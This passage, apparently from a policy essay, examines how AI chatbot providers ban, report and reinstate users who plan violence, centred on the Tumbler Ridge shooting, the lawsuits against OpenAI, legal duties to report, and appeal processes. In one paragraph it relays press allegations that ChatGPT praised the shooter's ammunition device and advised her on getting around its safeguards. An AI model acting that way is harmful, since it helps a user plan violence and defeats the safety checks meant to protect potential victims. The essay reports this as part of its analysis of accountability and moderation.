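That statement is weaker than it sounds, because warning signs are easy to see once you know how a case ended. The new criteria would also have to flag this account without flagging most of the others that reviewers saw that month. OpenAI could test this by giving a mixed batch of old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes.

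O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have relaxed them before the attack. If it did, rechecking the accounts it had recently banned for violence could have brought this one back to a reviewer in time. Any provider that relaxes its criteria should recheck these accounts, since there are few of them and it has already reviewed them.

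### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

OpenAI admits that it reviewed and banned Van Rootselaar's account, that staff considered a police referral but the company made none, and that Van Rootselaar came back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

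British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected the review team's recommendation to tell the RCMP. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), an advertisement for clients by the American law firm Edelson PC, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) also describes an internal debate, but probably relies on the same press coverage.

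Disagreement among reviewers wouldn't prove negligence. Trained assessors often disagree about hard cases, so in a group of a dozen, some would probably favour a referral even when one wasn't warranted. It matters more who made the final decision, what they knew about threats, and what reasons they recorded.

The plaintiffs also object to what ChatGPT wrote. The magazine *Mother Jones*, which relied partly on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI banned her over conversations that ChatGPT had encouraged.

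The hardest allegation to prove is that a referral would have saved anyone. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but the police had already dealt with her repeatedly without preventing it. OpenAI could have told them something new about what she was thinking of doing, and they might then have looked for weapons, but they might also have visited, found her calm and left.

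### Where the lawsuits stand

Victims and their families sued in California, where OpenAI is based. In early September 2026, lawyers announced 30 more lawsuits on behalf of witnesses. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

British Columbia then filed its own negligence suit on 21 September. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). None of the allegations had been tested in court at that point.

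OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI cites the role of local police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools in its motions. A trial in British Columbia would make it easier to compel evidence about what those institutions did, and OpenAI's share of the blame could shrink if they had also missed chances to intervene. Sharma responds that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

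OpenAI has also asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner requiring it to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On 3 December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, apart from passages about making explosives and other weapons. The logs should show how specific Van Rootselaar's plans were in June 2025, which matters most for judging OpenAI's decision.

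### The threshold for telling the police

Under its published rule before the attack, OpenAI might refer a case to police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter suggests that reviewers looked for a target, a means and a time. They can now refer someone who has mentioned none of these if other signs point to a risk of imminent violence. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

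Rijo reports that the policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires the danger to be "imminent and credible". So OpenAI changed what evidence reviewers can rely on more than how much danger they must find. The table applies both versions of the policy to invented users. The verdicts are judgements, since OpenAI's detailed criteria aren't public.

| | Older criteria | Current criteria |
|---|---|---|
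| The man with the former partner, once he plans to bring a knife on a Thursday | Probably a referral | A referral |
| The same man two weeks earlier, asking only about her shifts and her car | Probably no referral | Possibly a referral |
| A user who praises school shooters every night but names no school or date | No referral | Possibly a referral |
| The novelist | No referral | No referral |

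The older criteria worked badly when people kept details to themselves. Attackers often leave specific plans out of what they write, and someone who has chosen a date doesn't need to tell a chatbot. The current criteria address this problem, but their results depend more on who reviews the case.

I think the word "imminent" is the bigger problem. Van Rootselaar attacked almost eight months after the ban, so even a perfect reviewer might have concluded in June that nothing was about to happen. Waiting for a danger to become imminent makes sense for someone who can keep watching, such as a therapist who will see the patient again next week. A provider that closes the account won't see later signs. When it bans someone for planning violence, it should ask whether the danger is serious enough to report now to someone who can keep watching.

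### What OpenAI's referral figure leaves out

According to Rijo, OpenAI credits its 200-plus referrals between July and September 2026 with helping to disrupt violent plots. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be about one referral for every four million users. That rate could be too low or too high, depending on how many users are dangerous, which nobody knows.

As Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or whether the total had risen. The most useful missing number is how many referrals the police looked into and found harmless. Without it, a total of 200 referrals doesn't show how many disrupted a plot and how many only frightened a family.

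One of the two news reports OpenAI linked to as evidence is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking targets a particular person, so the police have someone to protect and can ask that person what else has happened. Reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case may have had no particular target to identify.

The other report is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accuse him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police arrested the farmer and held him for 54 days. He was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

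His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious flaw. Without the model's question, the police can't tell whether "Yes, on Sunday" refers to when he would see his son or when he would do it. A referral should include both sides of the relevant chats, any denials, and the reviewer's reasons for doubt, so that the police can weigh the evidence in the user's favour.

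The two cases show that a referral can reach the right police force, even abroad, but OpenAI chose the cases, so they aren't evidence that referrals usually work. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

Other providers reserve similar powers. Google's general policy allows it to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic commits to reporting imminent risks to children, and its child-safety reports far outnumber OpenAI's referrals over violence. But the law requires most of the child-safety reports, and many began with a matched image, which takes much less judgement to assess than a conversation.

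### What the law allows and requires

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally stops companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents. But a company may disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Congress removed the word "immediate" before "danger" in 2002, so the exception is somewhat broader than OpenAI's own threshold.

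The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and it covers only disclosures to government. A provider could use it to send the man's messages to the police, but not to his former partner.

It isn't clear that the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Judge Corley found that the company had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. Her finding settles only the sealing dispute. Even if the Act does apply, its exception allows a provider to report an emergency to the police. The provider would still have to consider other privacy laws and its own promises to users.

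US providers must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, and a large provider that knowingly and repeatedly fails to do so faces fines of up to $1 million. Since 2024, the duty has also covered the enticement and sex trafficking of children. This system works partly because the illegal thing is usually a file that a reviewer can recognise, and because one organisation receives every report. Planned violence doesn't usually involve such a file, and no single organisation receives every report of it.

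Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further. It requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. Unlike the Act's duty to suspend users, this duty also covers services that don't spread content to the public. A chatbot that stores conversations for its users could well count as a hosting service, in which case the man's plan to bring a knife would probably trigger the duty. No court appears to have decided this for private chats.

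Canada may soon regulate chatbots, but its bill so far does not include a similar duty. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026). The Logic reports that the bill covers public chatbots "that can mimic human-like relationships", which may leave out narrower tools such as a shop's AI assistant.

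Sharma welcomed the bill but objected that it doesn't require companies to report violent content to the police, which British Columbia had asked for (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, thinks its effect will depend on details still to be worked out (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). One such detail is whether a crisis protocol could satisfy the law by showing a helpline number to someone planning a shooting.

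A duty to report all "violent content" would be a mistake. It would cover a novelist's torture scenes, and a company that could be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, would send the police almost everything. A narrower duty to report a serious threat to life once a human reviewer has found one would not cover those scenes.

### Could a provider have a duty to warn?

Even without a reporting law, a court could decide that a provider owed a duty to the people its user attacked. In most American states, a person usually has no duty to protect others from someone else's violence or warn them of it. *Tarasoff*, the California decision about therapists, is the best-known exception.

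In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

So telling the police was not enough to save her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's duty to protect an intended victim can include warning the victim. It based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

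A plaintiff could argue that a provider has a similar relationship with some of its users. The man tells the model things that he tells nobody else, the provider's staff review them, and experts help to judge the danger. But the provider isn't treating him, has never met him and can do little to control him beyond closing his account. It also has hundreds of millions of other users, and a court could reasonably worry that a duty based on what users tell the model would force providers to monitor everyone.

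It would be easier to justify a duty that begins only when a human reviewer concludes that a user seriously threatens someone. Such cases are rare, so the burden would be small. But a company could avoid the duty by never reviewing anything, so the rule would reward companies for reviewing less. Lawmakers could fix that by requiring large providers to have a review process, a requirement that a court can't easily impose.

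*Tarasoff* also depends on an identifiable victim. In 1980, the same court refused to extend it to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which one. Under that rule, the man's former partner would have a much stronger claim than the families in Tumbler Ridge, unless the shooter named her victims or her school in the logged chats. And if OpenAI is right that British Columbian law governs those cases, *Tarasoff* wouldn't bind the court anyway.

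British Columbia also argues that OpenAI "assumed the risk" when it decided not to call the police, and that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe. This resembles another American rule, under which someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly. Usually the carelessness must have increased the danger or led someone to rely on the protection. That will be hard to show, because the police didn't know OpenAI had reviewed the account and so can't have relied on that review.

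In a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI told a federal court that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it couldn't have known would be less convincing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had read the conversations and considered calling the police.

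### Objections to telling the police

When attacks are rare, most referrals would concern people who were never going to attack anyone. In the earlier invented example, human review left 855 people who were rehearsing an attack and about 2,000 innocent users. If one in a hundred of those rehearsing would carry out the attack, referring everyone would mean more than 300 police visits for each attacker. The police would soon treat these reports as a low priority, including the few that mattered. A provider should therefore refer only the most serious cases and explain why each one stands out.

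After the shooting, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson PC. That is a good reason for care in how the police make contact, but it can't justify silence about someone who seems likely to kill.

A police visit could seriously harm some people. Many people who threaten violence are suicidal, and armed officers can make a crisis deadly. Someone with intrusive thoughts about harming her child could lose custody while the authorities worked out that she was ill and harmless. A provider could ask the police to involve a mental-health crisis team where one exists.

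People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might report them. The Logic describes the same tension in Canada's debate, where efforts to prevent violence could expose the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. The damage to trust depends heavily on the threshold for reporting. A user who knows that the provider reports only serious threats against other people can still talk about his depression, his debts or his anger at his boss.

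The worst risk comes from abusive governments. In some countries, the police would treat a joke about killing the president as a plot, and could torture the person who made it. The earlier formula for sanctions, *p* > *W* / (*W* + *rH*), shows how much this matters. Suppose the harm at stake, *H*, is 50 and a referral prevents half of it (*r* = 0.5). The harm to an innocent user, *W*, depends on the police and the courts.

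| Where the user lives | *W* | Refer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The police are careful | 5 | 17% |
| The police are violent or the courts unfair | 50 | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a provider shouldn't use one threshold everywhere. The formula also ignores what happens to a guilty user, which is hard to accept in countries where the punishment is torture. A provider could decline to report threats against rulers in those countries and still report a plan to kill a child or a former partner.

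Sending referrals through the FBI doesn't remove this risk, since the FBI may pass them on to a foreign government, as it did in the Brazilian case. OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. That should save time in an emergency, but a direct contact in an abusive state would also get referrals to abusive authorities sooner.

I think the case for referring the man with the former partner is strong if he lives somewhere with reasonably fair police. He has a real target, a weapon, a day and a place, and she doesn't know he is coming. The provider should contact the police before it closes his account, or at the same time, because the ban may anger him. It should also ask them to warn her, since *Tarasoff* shows what can happen when they only talk to him.

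### Telling parents

A parent may be able to do more about a teenager than the police can. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would notify parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's if the teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). A parent can lock away a gun, call a doctor or ask what is going on, and a false alarm to a parent does much less harm than a police visit.

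The notices reach only families that have linked their accounts, and the parents in those families probably already pay attention. A teenager who expects trouble can avoid linking or use an account the parent doesn't know about. Van Rootselaar described herself to ChatGPT as a minor, according to Judge Corley's ruling. The notices didn't exist at the time, and it is unclear whether one could have reached anyone in her case.

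Parents can also be the danger. A boy who writes about stabbing his father may be fantasizing about escape from a man who beats him, and a notice would tell the father about it. A girl's violent messages might be part of a conversation about being gay in a family that would throw her out. Before sending a notice, a reviewer should check whether the chats describe abuse at home, and if they do, contact a child-protection service instead. Any notice that is sent should tell the parent about the threat, such as talk of attacking a classmate, and leave out whatever else the teenager confided.

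If the teenager is planning to attack their parents, the parents need a warning more than anyone, but an automatic email is a bad way to give it. The people killed in Tumbler Ridge included the shooter's mother and brother. When family members may be the target, the provider should call the police and let them decide how to approach the family.

A notice to parents shouldn't replace a referral when the danger is serious, because some parents won't believe the notice and others will be too frightened of what might happen to their child to call anyone.

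### Recognising someone who comes back

A ban does little if the user can return unnoticed. Take the earlier example of a model that wrongly complies with one forbidden request in 200, and suppose that the provider closes each account after ten attempts. The user keeps opening new accounts until the provider recognises him on arrival, and then gives up. His overall chance of success depends on how often the provider recognises a returning user:

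| Share of returns recognised | Chance that he eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 2 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
| None | Certain, if he keeps trying |

Even a system that misses half of all returns therefore preserves most of the benefit of a ban, and one that misses nine in ten would still stop him about two times in three.

When a user who rehearses violence opens a new account, the bigger problem is that the provider loses his history. The new account has no record of the man's twenty nights of planning, so his next question about a parking space looks innocent. If the provider links the accounts, it can see that he has resumed the same plan after losing access once. That is strong new evidence, and the provider should use it to reconsider a referral it decided against the first time, a chance OpenAI missed with Van Rootselaar.

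O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would strengthen its detection of returning users, concentrate on the highest-risk offenders and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence. OpenAI found the second account after it learned the shooter's name, which suggests that something in the account linked it to her. A person searching for one known individual can find links that an automated system misses, but a provider can't search that way for millions of banned accounts. Concentrating on people banned for planning violence makes sense because there are few of them and missing one can lead to deaths.

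Matching also flags innocent people. Families share computers, flatmates share an internet connection, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. Suppose 500 people banned over violence come back in a year, and a system finds 450 of them but also wrongly matches one in 100,000 of 100 million innocent accounts. That makes 1,000 false matches, so less than a third of the system's matches would be right. The provider should therefore review each match and ban the account only if the review confirms it.

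Checking every user's identity document would make matching much more reliable, though someone could still use another person's account. It would also greatly reduce privacy. People who now ask about an illness or a violent husband under an invented name would have to attach their legal identity to the question, and people without documents would lose access. The documents would also attract thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside company that handled customer support.

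A provider could limit identity checks to accounts that resemble one it banned for planning violence. Most users would never have to show a document, and someone wrongly matched could show one to clear themselves. After the check, the provider could delete the image of the document and keep only the result. However, a woman hiding from her husband might reasonably refuse, so refusal alone shouldn't count as proof that someone is the banned user.

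Even perfect checks at one company wouldn't stop a banned user from going to another. Providers could share lists of people they have banned for planning violence, as they already share digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. But these lists would identify people rather than files, so one reviewer's mistake could shut someone out of every major model. Sharing is easiest to justify when the police have confirmed the threat, but by then they can protect the target more directly than any provider can.

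## Telling the user, hearing an appeal and allowing a return

Any provider that bans people will ban some by mistake. The banned user is often the only person who can explain what the software and reviewers misread. She can do that only if the provider tells her what it thinks she did and someone reads her answer.

### What a banned user gets today

OpenAI added an appeal route to its terms in November 2023 (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*). Anthropic and Google also have appeal routes. The table compares what the companies promise on their enforcement and appeals pages, including Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The entry on Anthropic's refunds comes from a summary of the company's terms in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination*.

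| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "May" notify the user | Can ban without notice | In the product or by email |
| Reason | "May" give details and reasons | No promise | No promise |
| How to appeal | Link in the email, or a web form | Form that opens after the user logs in | Link in the notice |
| Who reviews it | A human agent | The Safeguards team | No promise |
| Waiting time | No deadline | No deadline, and currently slower than normal | No deadline |
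| Data export | No promise | Yes, with possible restrictions | No promise |
| Refund | No promise | None after a violation | No promise |

OpenAI firmly commits only to reversing its decision if an appeal succeeds. Before that, it "may reassess" the case. It also warns that misuse of the complaints process can lead to action against the user. The warning makes sense for people who flood the form with junk, but it could deter someone with an honest appeal and little proof.

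Ban notices can give users very little explanation. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ban letters to users in Russia in October 2026 referred to suspicious signals that pointed to a rule violation. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that later that month, other users complained that Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. These bans probably had nothing to do with abuse, but a user whose letter mentions only "signals" might spend the whole appeal defending his conversations when he was banned over his passport.

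Users also can't easily tell whether a person has read their appeal. OpenAI stated in its report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user on OpenAI's forum claims to have received an automatic refusal after a mistaken mass ban. The user says OpenAI later restored the other accounts, but not those of people who had already appealed and lost. Nobody has confirmed this, though *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged at least one bug that wrongly suspended accounts. When a provider finds that a faulty rule caused a batch of bans, it should also restore the accounts of people whose appeals it refused, since the reviewers probably relied on the same rule.

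### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In the following six months, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The table also includes the two earlier periods.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
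| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Appeals rose roughly in line with bans in 2026, but they succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become better at spotting them, or the company may have reversed one large error in bulk. The rows also don't match exactly, because someone banned in December may appeal in January.

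The last column, at fewer than four bans in a thousand, is a poor measure of how often Anthropic bans people wrongly. Many banned accounts probably belong to spammers' software, which makes the total much larger without adding anyone who might appeal. Many wrongly banned people don't appeal because they give up or open another account. And a reviewer who sees the same alarming excerpt as the first reviewer may well repeat the mistake.

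The rate of wrongful bans could be much higher among people than among all banned accounts. As an invented example, suppose software ran 1.3 million of the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned in late 2025, and people ran the other 150,000. Suppose also that a third of the wrongly banned people appealed, and that reviewers recognised half of those mistakes. The 1,700 reversals would then imply about 10,200 wrongful bans, which is 0.7 per cent of all bans but nearly 7 per cent of the bans on people.

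The share of appeals that succeed isn't an error rate either, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. A guilty user has almost nothing to lose by appealing, so many of them probably try. Some reversals may also be lenient decisions about people who did break the rules, and others may be mistakes.

A provider could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of its bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If different reviewers examined 2,000 bans and found 60 of them wrong, the error rate would be about 3 per cent, with a margin of about 0.7 points either way. At ten minutes per case, the review would take one person about two months. The provider should sample bans for sustained abuse separately, since a sample of all bans might consist mostly of spam accounts. It should also invite the people in the sample to explain themselves, because they may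 know relevant facts that aren't in the transcript.

OpenAI has human raters check the output of its automated systems from time to time, but its report for 2024 gives no error rate for account closures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans or appeals, so outsiders can't make even the rough calculation that Anthropic's figures allow.

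### What the standards require

The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary standards for content moderation that civil-society groups and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Under the principles, a company should tell a user which content broke which rule and how it found the content. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, the user should be able to add information, and the company should explain the result. The principles also call for companies to publish how many appeals succeed, as Anthropic does.

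The Digital Services Act turns much of this into law:

- Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user the reasons when it suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. The reasons must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision.
- Article 20 requires an online platform to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software.
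- Article 21 lets users take a dispute with an online platform to a certified outside body. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform has to engage with it in good faith.

If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, Article 17 applies to many bans. Articles 20 and 21, like the duty in Article 23 to suspend repeat offenders, are limited to online platforms and don't fit private chats well.

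OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It doesn't specify which decisions, so a user banned over private chats can't be sure of having that right. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions in this report, so its figure for suspensions will include people who never lost access.

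OpenAI lists an AI chat interface and a phone number as its official point of contact for users in the EU, and Anthropic directs them to a chat tool. A user who believes an automated system banned her by mistake may therefore have to begin her appeal with another automated system. Neither company's page for EU users names an outside dispute body.

### How often outside reviewers disagree

Evidence from social media suggests that independent review changes many decisions. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that EU users had appealed internally by February 2026. Outside bodies disagree with the platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe sided against the platform in 59 per cent of nearly 3,000 decisions where it could see the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers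 disputes about six social networks from April 2025 to March 2026.

The Centre decided fewer than 150 cases about suspended accounts and overturned only 35 per cent of the suspensions. These cases are the closest comparison to a chatbot ban, and the rate is still far above Anthropic's 10.6 per cent. But people who appeal to an outside body may have stronger cases than those who use a company's own form, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic's reviewers are too harsh.

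The highest figures should be read with the most care. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of its concluded cases, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Users often win by default when a platform doesn't supply the content. Where User Rights carried out a full legal review, the figure was 72.1 per cent.

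Users who win an appeal often gain little from it. Users who went to User Rights got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7 per cent of cases against Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 7,000 cases by default, most of them about suspended accounts, because the platforms had not sent the content. Some platforms argued that bans for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. The Centre is right to reject this argument, because otherwise users who lose a whole account would have fewer rights than users who lose one post.

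Chatbot bans would be harder for such a body to review. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that led to a suspension, which works when one post broke a rule. But the last message from the man planning against his former partner might be a harmless question about parking, while the novelist's might be a torture scene. A reviewer who saw only those two messages would probably clear him and uphold her ban. The body would need to see the whole pattern, so the user would have to agree to share months of private conversations with another organisation.

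### A ban that stayed and a ban that didn't

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud storage, where software flagged them as possible child abuse. Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, his photos and his phone number, which was also through Google.

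The father explained the infection in an appeal, but Google denied the appeal. The police investigated him and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had struggled to reach him because his phone and email no longer worked. He sent Google the police report, but Google still did not restore the account.

No reviewer could have learned from the pictures alone why he took them. The explanation came first from him and then from the police, who had no reason to protect him. A provider should always reopen a case when an independent authority has investigated the same facts and found nothing wrong, though it doesn't have to accept every explanation. An outside dispute body might not have helped him either. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so people facing this very damaging accusation can't use it.

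A lawsuit filed in California on 9 April 2026 describes the opposite failure. The plaintiff, a woman suing under the name Jane Doe, accuses OpenAI of giving ChatGPT back to a man who was stalking her. These are allegations that no court had tested when she filed them. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives the following account:

1. On about 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI refused the appeal the same day.
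2. The next day, OpenAI told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored it.
3. On 13 November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name. She explained that he was using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.
4. In January 2026, the police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

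Doe knows about the emails because he copied her in on them, but she doesn't have his chat logs. The complaint claims that a human reviewer restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". However, that title comes from a screenshot he sent her about four weeks after the restoration, so the conversation may not have existed when the reviewer restored the account. A lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal called the restoration a decision by "a human being with full information", but the evidence in the complaint doesn't support a claim that strong.

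The weapons flag could also have been a false positive even if the man was dangerous. He was using ChatGPT to write at great length about breathing, suffocation and medical conspiracies, and a weapons classifier might have wrongly flagged some of that. A reviewer who checked only whether he was building a weapon could have restored the account in good faith and missed the stalking. Before restoring an account it closed over violence, a provider should review the original accusation and also search the account's history for other dangers.

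Doe's report should have reopened the case whatever happened in August, because she was an independent source with first-hand knowledge that no classifier could have supplied. On 13 April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe had asked for this by email five months earlier but got it only after a lawsuit.

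What a provider tells a user when it restores his access also matters. Doe argues that the apology strengthened the man's belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. If a provider has cleared a user of only one accusation, it should tell him exactly that. If it is giving him a second chance after a real violation, it shouldn't call the ban a mistake.

### When to withhold the reasons

A full explanation can put someone in danger. If the provider told the man who asked about his former partner's shifts and car why it had banned him, he might conclude that she had reported him, and blame her. The explanation could also warn him that the police were on their way.

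The provider could instead tell him that it closed the account under its rules on violence, without mentioning the messages, any outside report or any referral. He would still learn something from the ban itself. If the police need him not to know that anyone is watching, the provider may have to delay the ban briefly while its model refuses to discuss the plan.

Notifying a user who is trying to get malware is a smaller problem, because he already knows what he typed. The provider can tell him which rule he broke and on what dates without giving much away, but it should withhold the classifier's scores and the exact message that crossed the threshold.

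A provider that withholds reasons from everyone by habit could harm innocent users. It should need a specific ground for withholding them in each case, such as a live investigation or a person at risk, and should set a date to check whether that ground still holds. The reviewer who hears the appeal should see the whole file even when the user can't. Article 17 leaves room for withholding some details, since it requires reasons to be only as specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances.

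### Who should hear the appeal

The reviewer of an appeal should have played no part in the ban. They should read the history and the user's explanation before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person can decide.

Some appeals need a specialist. A security engineer can tell whether a penetration test looks genuine, and someone trained in mental health is less likely to mistake intrusive thoughts for a plan. For bans over violence, two people should have to agree before the provider restores the account, because wrongly restoring it can put another person in danger, while a short delay harms an innocent user much less.

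Reviewing every appeal is affordable. Spending ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 70 full-time staff, compared with about 2,000 to review every ban. Serious cases would need far more than ten minutes, but many others would concern an unsupported region or a spam account and need less.

A decision to reject an appeal should not always be final. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI told her former boyfriend that it would consider no further appeals, then reversed itself the next day. Google allows up to two appeals for some disabled accounts, according to the campaign group No AI Lockout's *Public Data* page. A fixed limit discourages people from sending the same complaint every week, but it could also exclude late evidence such as the father's police report, which arrived long after his first appeal. Providers would do better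 to limit repeat appeals but make an exception for new evidence.

### Terms for coming back

Some people who deserved a ban could later return safely. A provider might let them back after a fixed period, once their conduct has changed, or with fewer features.

A fixed suspension is easy to understand and suits conduct that a person can stop. It would work for the man who torments the model, because he would do little harm if he started again. It is poorly suited to someone who planned an attack, because the provider learns nothing about him while he is away.

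The provider can observe a change in conduct only after it has let the user back in. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a returning user will abuse the service again. Within two months, the provider catches 80 per cent of those who do and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who have reformed. If a user goes two months without a flag, the chance that he is still abusing the service falls to about 8 per cent. A trial period is therefore worthwhile for someone who used to ask for malware, though the provider might withhold access to the API and to coding tools that can run programs.

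The same trial would show almost nothing about the man with the former partner. If the provider had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing that he had resumed his planning, two quiet months would lower the figure from 30 per cent to about 29. His ban should stay in place unless there is evidence from outside the account, such as confirmation from the police, that the danger has passed. The provider should not ask the woman for her consent, because that would make her responsible for a decision that could anger him.

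The man who repeatedly asked for sexual content about children also has a weak claim to return. He kept asking after many refusals, and if the model failed to refuse even once, he could get that content. A provider could consider a new application after several years, but it has no duty to take that risk.

### The novelist's appeal

Suppose a reviewer misreads the torture scene and the provider bans the novelist for planning violence. None of the terms for return should apply to her, because her behavior doesn't need to change.

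Her notice should name the rule on violence and give the dates of the conversations. There is no investigation to protect and no real victim, so the provider can also quote the passages. She can then reply with the chapter they came from and an outline of the book. If the notice mentioned only suspicious signals, she might guess that someone had stolen her password and write an appeal about that.

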